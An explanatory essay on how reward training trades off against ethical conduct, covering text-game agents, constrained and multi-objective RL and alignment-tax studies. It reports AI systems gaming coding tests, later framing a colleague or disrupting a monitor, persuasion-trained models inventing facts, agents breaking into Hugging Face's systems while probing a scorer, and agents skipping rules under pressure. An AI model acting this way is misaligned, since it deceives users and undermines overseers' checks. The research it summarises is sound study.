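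But dividing by progress can make an agent that commits a murder for a large number of points look better than one that tells a single lie and makes little progress. The ratio also stops making sense when progress is close to zero or negative. In the game *Zork I*, an agent called NAIL, which follows hand-written rules of thumb, finished with fewer points than it started with, so its immorality per unit of progress would be negative. A fairer measure would be how often the agent chose a harmful option in scenes where a harmless one was available.

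It is hard to say how much of the increase to 162 comes from longer play, because the published scores are totals. If the agent had simply made more of the same kinds of choices as the random player, we would expect all violations to rise by similar amounts, but trespassing rose by 97 per cent and spying by 30. This is only weak evidence that the agent's choices were different in kind, because the games vary so much. Better evidence comes from an agent trained with an "artificial conscience", a penalty on choices that a classifier labelled harmful. It earned nearly as many points with far fewer violations, so most of the extra violations were not necessary for playing well.

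The random and trained players faced the same games, so training for points probably caused the higher totals. The experiment does not show whether training taught the agent to prefer harmful options or led it to more places where harm was possible.

### Language models that learn to please an audience

Researchers can compare a language model before and after reward training, and the earlier version already writes sensible and mostly honest text. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) made this comparison with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the models to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and instructed them to stay truthful.

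For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou kept the message that the majority chose, threw the other away, and trained the model to make the winner more probable. In symbols, training minimised

−log π(m | a),

averaged over the examples, where a is the source material and m is the winning message together with the reasoning that the model wrote before it. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. It is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, since the model only imitates the winners and never receives a numerical reward, but the audience's choice does the work of a reward. A second version, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

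The audience saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, so an invented detail could win votes with little risk of losing any. The reward left out truth, much as the reward in the two-goods example left out y.

The trained models became more persuasive. The Qwen model trained with text feedback beat its earlier version about 57.5 per cent of the time on social media posts. In the one case that El and Zou tested with real people, participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

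A stronger language model, GPT-4o, then judged 1,024 new messages from each version for five kinds of misconduct. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
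| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates of harmful behaviour rose. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

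El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is the Llama model's change from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is more substantial, as Qwen went from about 17 false posts to about 49. In the same task, however, Llama became more truthful as it became more popular.

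Some of the increases also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personalities with only demographic details, such as age, education and income, populist rhetoric still rose by 19 per cent on average and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Disinformation in campaigns did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent.

El and Zou compared each model with its own earlier version on the same task, so the change in behaviour can reasonably be attributed to training. The role of the reward is less certain, because any further training on a model's own writing could make it a little more careless. A better control would be a model trained on the same number of messages picked at random. The evidence that the reward was responsible is strongest for populism and misrepresentation, where rates rose on average with both audiences, and weakest for unsafe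 encouragement.

### Language models that cheat on tests

Programming tasks can reward cheating more directly, because an automatic test decides whether an answer passes, and a model may find a way to pass without solving the problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned such tricks in its training environments later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not check this directly because they had neither the models nor the environments.

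*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. The researchers used two sizes of Olmo, from a fully open project, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI. They removed the easy problems from a set of programming problems and left three loopholes in the tests. A model earned 4 units of reward for passing the tests, whether or not it used a loophole, and 1 for laying out its reasoning in the right format.

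Golechha and colleagues told the models about the loopholes in one of two ways, because a model cannot exploit a loophole it never finds. In one set of runs, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the loopholes, such as blog posts and news articles, and then gave instructions that did not mention the loopholes.

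All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the first kind, even though they were asked not to. In the runs with invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. This fits the point that reward strengthens only behaviour that occurs during training.

To see whether cheating led to wider misconduct, Golechha and colleagues gave the models six further tests, including whether a model would frame a colleague and whether it would disrupt a monitoring system. They also trained control models in the same way, except that the loopholes were closed. El and Zou's study lacks this control. If a model that could cheat behaves worse than one that could not, further training alone cannot explain the difference.

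After training with the invented documents, the larger Olmo model misbehaved in about 6 per cent of cases across the six tests, significantly more than its control. The smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases in one run and 10.0 per cent in another, but its control had also become more likely to misbehave, so the increase was less clearly significant. Most of the 12.8 per cent came from a single test, in which the model framed its colleague 65 per cent of the time. Without that test, its average would have been 2.4 per cent. In the second run it framed its colleague 39 per cent of the time, so chance during training seems to matter a great deal.

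The invented documents alone made the larger models of both families more misaligned, before any reward training. Anthropic had not seen this in its own models. In some runs where Golechha and colleagues mistakenly combined the documents with the instructions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat and then misbehaved less than the comparison models.

These experiments provide good evidence that reward caused the cheating. All four models learned to cheat in at least one setting, and cheating earned full reward. The experiments also provide some evidence that learning to cheat can cause wider misconduct, but this happened only in some models. Anthropic's result may well be correct for its own models, but it does not seem to hold for language models trained for reward in general.

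An incident outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. One would expect this both of agents that had learned, over many rounds of training, that passing a test is what counts and of agents that were simply trying very hard to pass the current test.

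METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not examine earlier incidents from the models' training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask, among other questions about such incidents, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. The agents that caused harm in this incident had probably undergone a good deal of reward training, but so far the incident does not show that the training was the cause.

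### Breaking rules under instruction

Instructions alone can also make a model break rules. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models, without training them, on office tasks such as producing a salary report. They turned laws and security standards, including the European Union's data protection law, into 847 rules that a program can check, and built 4,128 scenarios around them. Each scenario has its own simulated databases, files and services, and the system logs every action the agent takes. The agent's standing instructions include a charter that requires it to follow the rules.

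The experimenters then worded the requests to put pressure on the agent. A message might appear to come from the chief executive, set a very tight deadline, appeal to the agent's sympathy, or leave the task vague. The compliance score starts at 100 per cent and falls with the share of applicable rules that the agent breaks, and serious violations count for more.

Without pressure, the six models for which Zhao and colleagues report a baseline had compliance scores between 94 and 99 per cent. An appeal to authority alone lowered their scores by an average of 49 points, and urgency alone by 35. When the experimenters combined the two, all twelve models scored between 18 and 52 per cent but still completed between 82 and 98 per cent of their tasks. GPT-5, for instance, finished 98.2 per cent of tasks with a compliance score of 35.2. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score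 higher or lower.

Each model had the same weights (the numbers that training sets) for the calm request and the urgent one, so the change in wording caused the fall in compliance. The behaviour still closely resembles the trade-off in the text games, with completed tasks in place of points and broken rules in place of violations.

The way developers connect the agents also matters. GPT-4o scored 72.1 per cent under combined pressure when it worked alone and wrote out its reasoning between actions, and 38.5 per cent when several copies divided the work. The copies completed more tasks, 96.8 per cent against 88.5 per cent for the single agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each copy attended to its own part of the job and none kept track of the whole policy.

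They also suggest a deeper cause: reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards models for being helpful, which makes them too ready to obey anyone who sounds important. This is plausible and would make reward training partly responsible after all, but their experiment does not test it because it does not compare models with and without that stage of training. A developer who finds a deployed agent skipping security checks therefore cannot assume that its reward is the cause, since an instruction to hurry may be enough to produce the same behaviour.

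## What a trade-off is and how to write one down

An agent can be worse than it needs to be at both its job and its conduct, and such an agent can improve at one without getting worse at the other. So if an office agent finishes fewer tasks once it stops skipping security checks, the drop doesn't prove that better conduct requires finishing fewer tasks.

### Dominated policies and the Pareto frontier

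Imagine a plot with reward on the vertical axis and harm on the horizontal axis. Each policy is a point, placed at its average reward and harm over many games, and better policies lie towards the top left. Take four policies:

| Policy | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 8 |

B earns more than D and does less harm, so anyone who cares only about these two measures should prefer B. The standard term, used in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), is that B Pareto-dominates D. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Here, those are A, B and C, which form the upper left edge of the points on the plot.

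Reward and harm trade off only along this edge. Starting from A, the only way to do less harm is to accept less reward. Switching from D to B gains one point of reward and removes two units of harm. Someone who knew only about D and C would see the reward fall from 4 to 0 and might conclude that doing less harm than D always means giving up reward.

In Mujtaba and colleagues' text-game results, the players that could read the true labels dominate the random player on average, but they do not dominate the agent trained for reward, which earned far more points.

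In a realistic environment, researchers can't see the whole frontier. They see only the policies they have managed to train, and better ones may exist. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the two goals and found some better policies.

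Different training methods can also produce different frontiers from the same starting point. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two ways of training a Qwen language model to attach less value to power. It plots the intended change against the side effects on the model's other values for six snapshots of the model under each method. Each method has its own frontier, so the side effects that seem to come with the change depend on the training method.

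### Why reward falls when conduct improves

Suppose someone adds a control to a game agent. Its violations fall, but its score also falls, from 30 to 18. The 12 lost points can have three causes:

- **The reward requires the harm.** If the game awards points for the killing itself, an agent that spares the guard cannot earn them by any route.
- **The agent never learned a harmless route.** A side door may lead to the same points, but an agent that learned early on to kill the guard had little reason to look for it.
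- **The control disturbs choices in which nothing ethical is at stake.** The agent may, for example, pull the wrong lever when it tries to open a vault.

Reward and conduct truly conflict only over points the agent can earn only by causing harm. If these make up 3 of the 12 points, better training or a more careful control could in principle recover the other 9.

Even mild disturbance can noticeably reduce reward. Suppose the vault has three harmless levers with action values of 3, 2 and 1. The softmax agent earns 2.58 on average, as it did at the gate. Now suppose a control gives each lever a probability of one third, and the agent acts on the average of its own probabilities and the control's. Its average reward falls to about 2.29. The agent loses 0.29 each time it meets such a choice, with no gain in safety because all three levers are harmless.

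Researchers can partly separate the three causes. They can switch the control off in scenes where every option is harmless and measure how much reward returns. They can also train a new agent with the harmful options removed. If the new agent matches the old score, a harmless route to that score existed. If it falls short, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have missed the route again.

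In the Jiminy Cricket games, steering agents away from actions labelled immoral removed nearly all of their immoral behaviour and only slightly reduced their progress. So at most a small part of the reward they had earned required acting immorally.

A conflict can also shrink once an agent learns more about its environment. In a simulation from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent has its own task but also a duty to rescue a person in danger. An agent trained on both goals together learned that it did not have to leave immediately to arrive in time. If a rule had made it leave at the first sign of danger, it would have earned less reward and saved no more people.

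Researchers who train language models call the lost performance an alignment tax or a safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training),

where Φ is a score on general tests. This is easy to apply, but it adds together losses from every cause, so a large tax is weak evidence that a safe model has to be a less capable one.

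Some researchers treat the loss as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes this in its definition, in which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". It cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the safer version lost more ability. But these are only two points on the plot, and both may lie well below the frontier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how people evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall.

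Results from newer training methods support this more cautious view. *BSO* (2026) compares its new method with several established ones that make a model safer but less helpful. It reports that the new method improves both safety and helpfulness for both language models tested. If that holds up, the older methods were below the frontier, even though their results trace a curve that could easily be taken for it, and part of the loss in helpfulness was avoidable.

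*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) contains a clear example of disturbance. When safety training changed parts of a Mistral model that its reasoning depended on, the model scored 27.78 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, which is little better than guessing. When the researchers trained other parts of the model and also corrected for conflicts between safety and utility, it scored 53.46 per cent. A model can refuse a harmful request without forgetting history or chemistry, so most of that difference cannot be a conflict between safety and knowledge.

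The correction changes the direction in which each training step moves the model. Suppose reasoning improves along (1, 0) and a safety step points along (−1, 1), so the step would improve safety but damage reasoning. Removing the part that opposes reasoning leaves (0, 1), which still improves safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses this method and proves that it removes the tax to first order, meaning that the guarantee covers the direct effect of very small steps. But if the safety step points along (−1, 0.1), the correction leaves only (0, 0.1). The paper acknowledges that severe conflicts can hold back safety in this way. The model is then less safe, and a comparison of test scores would not show this.

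### The coin-flip baseline

Suppose someone has only the two finished agents A and C, and wants something in between. She can toss a weighted coin before each game to decide which agent will play. If A plays with probability p, the averages are

R = p·R_A + (1 − p)·R_C

H = p·H_A + (1 − p)·H_C,

where R is reward and H is harm. As p goes from 0 to 1, both averages change in the same proportion, so the result moves along a straight line from C to A. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy. With the numbers above, a fair coin gives a reward of 5 and a harm of 5.

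The coin requires no training, harm classifier or knowledge of the game, so it sets a minimum standard for any control that moves an agent between two existing kinds of behaviour. If the control's results lie on the line, the coin would do equally well on average. A useful control should give results above the line, with more reward for the same harm.

B has a reward of 5 and a harm of 6, so the fair coin dominates it. B is on the frontier if people must pick a single agent, but not if they may mix A with C.

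She has to toss the coin once per game, because tossing it at every step could make the agents disrupt each other's plans. Say that A gets past the guard by putting on a stolen uniform and then giving him an order, while C leaves the road and then climbs the wall. If a fair coin picks the agent at each of the two steps, half of all games combine the first step of one plan with the second step of the other, and the averages can fall below the line. A step-by-step control can also end up above the line if it overrides the agent mainly where harm is at stake. Policy shaping works step by step, so its results could fall on either side of the line.

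In some settings, people will not accept decisions made at random. Roijers and colleagues point out that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a website that randomly varies what it shows each customer raises questions of accountability. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam whose gates might open at random and flood a town, which nobody would allow however good the average outcome was.

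Alternating between actions can sometimes replace choosing between them by coin flip. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White with a single situation and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals. With a discount rate of 0.9, always taking the third action earns a total of 10 on each goal. Alternating between the first two earns about 15.8 on one goal and 14.2 on the other.

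### An exchange rate, a ceiling or a ranking

A person who wants to set the balance must express it in a form that an agent or a control can use. The three common ways to do this give different results even for A, B and C.

| Formulation | What the person chooses | Selected without mixing | Selected with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | An exchange rate λ | A if λ < 1, C if λ > 1 | The same |
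| Limit on harm | A ceiling, here 6 | B | A in 60% of games, C in 40% |
| Strict priority | A ranking, here low harm first | C | C |

**The weighted sum** gives each policy the score R − λH and selects the policy with the highest score. λ is the number of points of reward a person would give up to avoid one unit of harm. At λ = 0.5, A, B and C score 5, 2 and 0, so A is selected. At λ = 2, they score −10, −7 and 0, so C is selected.

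No value of λ selects B. B beats A only if λ is above 1.25, but B's score is negative once λ passes 5/6, so it loses to C, whose score is always 0. This happens because B lies below the straight line from A to C on the plot, and a weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the whole set, called its convex hull. If B had a reward of 7 instead of 5, it would lie above that line, and any λ between 0.75 and about 1.17 would select it.

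Roijers and colleagues give an example where this matters. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, for instance because it pleases more clients, even though it doesn't score highest under any pair of weights.

The same property can make λ a poor way to adjust the balance gradually. Raising it slowly from 0 changes neither harm nor reward until it reaches 1, when both drop from 10 to 0. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about power stations, where doubling the weight on output doesn't necessarily double the output.

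The jump is less sharp when an agent makes many separate choices, because each choice can change at a different λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) samples several answers from a language model for each request and picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness. The average harm exceeds the chosen limit until λ reaches a certain value, and raising λ further loses helpfulness unnecessarily.

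A weight that works in ordinary situations may also fail in unusual ones. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* calculates the smallest weight on moral duties that guarantees ethical behaviour in the rescue simulation. That weight is 0.53 if the agent always begins in the same state, but 3.56 if it must behave ethically from every possible state.

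**A limit on harm** asks for the most reward that an agent can earn while its average harm stays below a ceiling. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ 6.

A breaks this limit. Of the other two, B earns more, so B is the best choice if people have to pick a single agent. If they can mix agents, A can play in 60 per cent of games, which brings the average harm to exactly 6 and the average reward to 6. Banning mixing lowers the reward by one point here, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that in other problems the loss can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

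A ceiling can also be impossible to meet. If the player in a text game must go through a scene where every option breaks a rule, no policy can keep violations at zero.

Limits and weighted sums are closely related. The standard method turns the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and gives each policy the score

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(H(π) − 6).

At λ = 1, A scores 10 − 4 = 6, C scores 0 + 6 = 6, and B scores 5. A scores more than 6 at any lower λ, and C does at any higher λ, so the best score is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 6. This minimum equals the reward of the best mixture within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two are equal in general, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit and that agents can randomise. Without mixing, the best policy within the limit is B, whose reward of 5 is 1 below the minimum.

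Even with the right λ, a fixed reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit. At λ = 1, the 60 per cent mixture ties with A, with C and with every other mixture of the two, so an agent trained on that reward could settle on A and do 10 units of harm without losing any reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the best policy within the limit is always among those that tie, but the reward alone doesn't distinguish it from the others. More generally, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward function can express the class of problems that includes constrained ones. One remedy is to keep adjusting λ during training, raising it while harm is above the limit and lowering it while harm is below.

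A person who sets a limit on harm also has to say whether it applies to the average or to every game. The 60 per cent mixture meets an average limit of 6, but it does 10 units of harm in six games out of ten. If B does 6 units in every game, B becomes the best choice under a per-game limit. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can sometimes be late if he is usually on time, whereas the other pays a fine for each late arrival and needs a plan that works every day. An average limit suits minor harms that even out over time, but it doesn't suit killing, because sparing the guard in one game doesn't make up for killing him in another.

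**Strict priority** ranks the measures by importance. The agent first minimizes harm, and considers reward only when choosing among policies that are equally good on harm. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning methods that provably arrive at such policies.

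With A, B and C, giving priority to low harm leads to the same choice as any λ above 1. A large enough λ can have the same effect as strict priority when there are only a few policies, but not always when harm can vary smoothly. Suppose a policy that does h units of harm can earn a reward of √h. The weighted sum √h − λh is highest at h = 1/(4λ²), so the agent accepts some harm however large λ is, whereas strict priority would require h = 0.

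The drawback of a ranking is that reward almost never affects the choice. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, the smallest gain on the top measure outweighs any gain on the next one. If an alternative to C earned 1,000 points with 0.001 units of harm, strict priority would still select C, which earns zero.

### Choosing among finished policies

All three formulations ask a person to commit to something before seeing the results. Roijers and colleagues argue that it is often better to choose afterwards, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than choosing among real alternatives. Few people could say in advance how many minutes saved by a faster train would make up for a spoiled view. Researchers can compute a range of good policies, discard the dominated ones, and let people choose from the rest.

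*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and colleagues did this for liver transplants. Sharing organs more widely gives sicker patients a better chance, but the organs must travel farther. They simulated hundreds of allocation rules, recorded deaths, regional differences and transport distances for each, and plotted the frontier. They left policymakers to choose among the rules on it.

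This also affects who makes the decision. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who writes a combined reward is guessing both what people want and how the agent will respond, and that engineers should not carry this responsibility for important decisions. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, whose planner typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers tune the weights until the car does well in test scenarios. The weights distribute risk, although nobody claims that they express a defensible view of how to do so.

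Keeping the measures separate also makes mistakes easier to find. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If it has only one combined value, it can report that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, but its owner would learn little from that. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then tell whether the robot had overestimated the risk or given too much weight to avoiding the dog. For similar reasons, Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2018 to treat each part of alignment as its own objective, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses a list of rewards instead of a single one to keep ethical trade-offs visible.

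The text-game measure of total violations is itself a weighted sum with implicit equal weights, so one white lie counts as much as one killing. Anyone who balances reward against this total also accepts those weights, unless they look at the separate scores for each type of violation.

### Harms that nobody should trade for reward

In a weighted sum, enough reward can outweigh any harm. At λ = 2, a policy that does 10 more units of harm ranks higher if it earns 21 more points, whatever the harm is. Hayes and colleagues note that many people may find it unacceptable to combine moral questions with economic outcomes in this way. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) frames the objection in terms of vetoes, where some laws and safety rules override the case for being helpful instead of being weighed against it.

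Vetoes also have a practical advantage, because in a weighted sum a large enough reward can outweigh any harm. Suppose λ is 1.5, which selects C, and the game's author then doubles all the points. A now has a reward of 20 and a score of 5, so the weighted sum selects A and its 10 units of harm. A ceiling of 6 would still hold average harm at 6, and strict priority would still select C.

Wang's deeper objection is that some options have no exchange rate. A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and thought neither option better. The options were not exactly equal either, because then a slight improvement to one would settle the choice, and learning that he could contribute a little more to the war would not settle it. No single number can represent such preferences. A weighted sum produces an answer anyway,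 and an agent that relies on one cannot recognise that the choice was hard.

The Pareto frontier does not solve this problem. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on a frontier, since each does better on one measure. The frontier excludes options that nobody has reason to choose, but it doesn't show whether the choice among the remaining options is obvious or agonising.

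Defenders of a single reward can answer that it works whenever a person's preferences meet certain conditions. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the total of one reward can capture everything we mean by goals, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify what this requires. In the standard theory of choice under risk, one requirement is continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Strict priority violates continuity, because someone who ranks avoiding death above all else would refuse any gamble that included a death, however unlikely, if a safe option existed.

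Hardly anyone acts as if avoiding a serious harm must outrank everything else, however unlikely the harm is. People drive to the shops, although driving carries a small risk of killing someone, and an agent that gave strict priority to minimizing that risk would never drive. This is a strong objection to giving serious harms strict priority at any probability. It is a weaker objection to a rule such as "do not kill the guard", which forbids a deliberate act and which the agent can usually obey without giving up much.

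Another reply is that a ceiling on harm implies an exchange rate between reward and harm, even if the person who set it refuses to state one. With A and C mixed, raising the ceiling from 6 to 7 would add one point of reward. Someone who keeps it at 6 therefore acts as if avoiding one unit of harm were worth at least one point. This is true, and it is worth telling people how much reward they give up by setting a ceiling. But the implied rate depends on the environment as well as on the person. If all the rewards doubled, the rate would double too, even if nobody's view of harm had changed.

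The replies show that not every harm should take strict priority over reward, but they do not show that all harms should be weighed against reward at the same rate. For an agent in a text game, it seems reasonable to forbid a few grave acts wherever a harmless option exists, and to penalize or cap white lies and trespassing. This requires a separate, accurate measure of each kind of harm. If a classifier wrongly flags opening a door as harmful, the agent loses a few points under a weighted sum, but under a strict ban it never goes through the door, however much reward lies behind it.

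## Setting the balance during training

The most direct way to make an agent give up some reward for better conduct is to set the trade-off between the two during training. This approach is hard to match with controls added after training, because an agent that learns under a restriction can learn to take it into account when planning.

### Changing the reward or the choice

Reward shaping adds a term to the reward. In its simplest form the agent receives

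r′ = r − λh,

where r is the game's own reward and h is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted sum of reward and harm, applied at every step.

The extra term can also be a bonus for good conduct. For their network study, Mujtaba and colleagues trained comparison agents on a rescaled version of the usual reward plus λ times a bonus, which was 1 if the agent's action helped to protect the critical servers and 0 otherwise. They preferred a bonus because damage to those servers was rare during training. But a bonus can also lead to reward hacking. If an agent earns the bonus for repairing a server but gets nothing when nobody attacks it, the agent could in principle get more reward by letting the attacker in and then repairing the damage. They do not report any agent doing this.

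Policy shaping during training leaves the reward unchanged. The program lowers the action value of a flagged action just before the agent chooses, and the agent keeps learning from the game's points.

The difference matters most before the harm occurs. Suppose the agent passes a sword on its way to the gate and can kill the guard only if it picks the sword up. Killing is worth 3 and deception 2, so the agent learns that the sword is worth having. If the reward for killing is reduced to 1.5, deception becomes the best action at the gate with or without the sword, and the agent has no reason to fetch it, even though fetching it carries no penalty. If killing is instead marked down only at the moment of choice, and the learning rule doesn't take the markdown into account, the agent will still value the sword at 3 and may go out of its way to get a weapon that it then rarely uses.

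### The artificial conscience at the gate

Hendrycks and colleagues called their version of policy shaping an artificial conscience. The makers of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark later used a similar one, which Mujtaba and colleagues write as

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[f(s, a) > γ].

The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. In this formula γ is a threshold and has nothing to do with the discount rate. Each step of the game goes as follows:

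1. The agent estimates an action value Q for every available action.
2. A classifier gives every action a harm score f.
3. The program subtracts λ from the value of each action whose score is above γ, and leaves the other values alone.
4. The agent turns the adjusted values into probabilities with softmax and picks an action.
5. The game returns its usual reward, and the agent updates its estimates.

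At the gate, killing is worth 3, deceiving 2 and walking round 1. The result depends on which actions the classifier flags and on the size of λ.

| Penalty | Kill | Deceive | Walk round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 on killing | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 2 on killing and deception | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 on killing and deception | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | > 0.99 |

If only killing is penalised, any penalty above 1 makes deception the agent's highest-valued action. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would then lie to the guard every time, and one that uses softmax would still break a moral rule in 79 per cent of its encounters with him. So the choice of which acts to penalise matters as much as the size of the penalty. Penalising deception by the same amount as killing makes killing more likely than penalising killing alone, because killing is still valued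 1 higher than deception. Walking round becomes the highest-valued action only when the shared penalty exceeds 2.

The penalty also has to match the scale of the game's points. If killing earned 30 points, a penalty of 2 would lower its value only to 28, and the agent would hardly change its behaviour.

### The Jiminy Cricket experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues built the classifier by further training RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on short scenarios labelled as right or wrong by everyday moral standards. During a game, the program put "I" in front of each command and passed only that sentence to the classifier, so the rating of "I take the bread" could not depend on whose bread it was.

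It was not very accurate. Given one immoral command and one other command from the games, it would score the immoral one higher about 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged about one in ten of the commands that were not immoral. They set λ at 10, which they describe as effectively a ban.

The researchers trained CALM, the agent from the earlier comparison, for 15,000 steps per run, with 125 runs per method. They also tried reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, and they tested both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier. One further variant used the classifier's raw score without a threshold, and another replaced the classifier with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is.

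| Method | Judge of harm | Immorality | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | none | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Reward shaping | classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Policy shaping | classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Policy shaping, no threshold | classifier | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Policy shaping | pleasantness model | 2.44 | 3.96 |
| Reward shaping | true labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Policy shaping | true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |

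With the classifier, policy shaping lowered immorality by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text reports a reduction of 64 per cent and an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but its tables support only 39 per cent and 22 games. Immorality rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for slightly more than half of the total reduction, and without them the reduction would be about 26 per cent. In *Starcross*, neither the ordinary agent nor the one with a conscience made any progress, so the improvement there is not evidence about a trade-off with reward.

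Using the true labels cut immorality by 96 per cent. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.13 to situations that the underlying agent could not avoid. Since the control was otherwise the same, the classifier's mistakes caused most of the immorality that remained when it was used.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that policy shaping works better than reward shaping, but they compared a near-ban through policy shaping with a small reward penalty. An agent that loses half a point for a theft will still steal if the theft leads to five points. A reward penalty of 10 might have done much better, or it might have discouraged the agent from trying anything, and we can't tell which from the published comparison. As the researchers acknowledge, reward shaping also has the advantage that the penalty can depend on an action's actual effects.

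The version without a threshold did worse on both measures. With the threshold at 0.39, a harmless command with a score of 0.3 loses nothing, but without a threshold it loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 from its value, so the classifier's uncertainty distorts ordinary choices.

The pleasantness model allowed more immorality overall than the ordinary classifier, but less of the most severe kind, such as killing and torture, where it scored 0.040 compared with 0.054. Someone who cares far more about killing than about trespassing might reasonably prefer the pleasantness model.

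### Whether performance suffered

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that their method steered agents "without sacrificing performance". This is nearly right on average, since completion with the classifier fell only from 3.68 to 3.64 per cent, a relative loss of about 1 per cent. Completion rose in 13 games, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. It doubled in *Enchanter* and roughly halved in *Sherlock*. This looks more like chance variation between runs than a consistent loss, but the tables give no measure of spread, so a small loss could easily go undetected.

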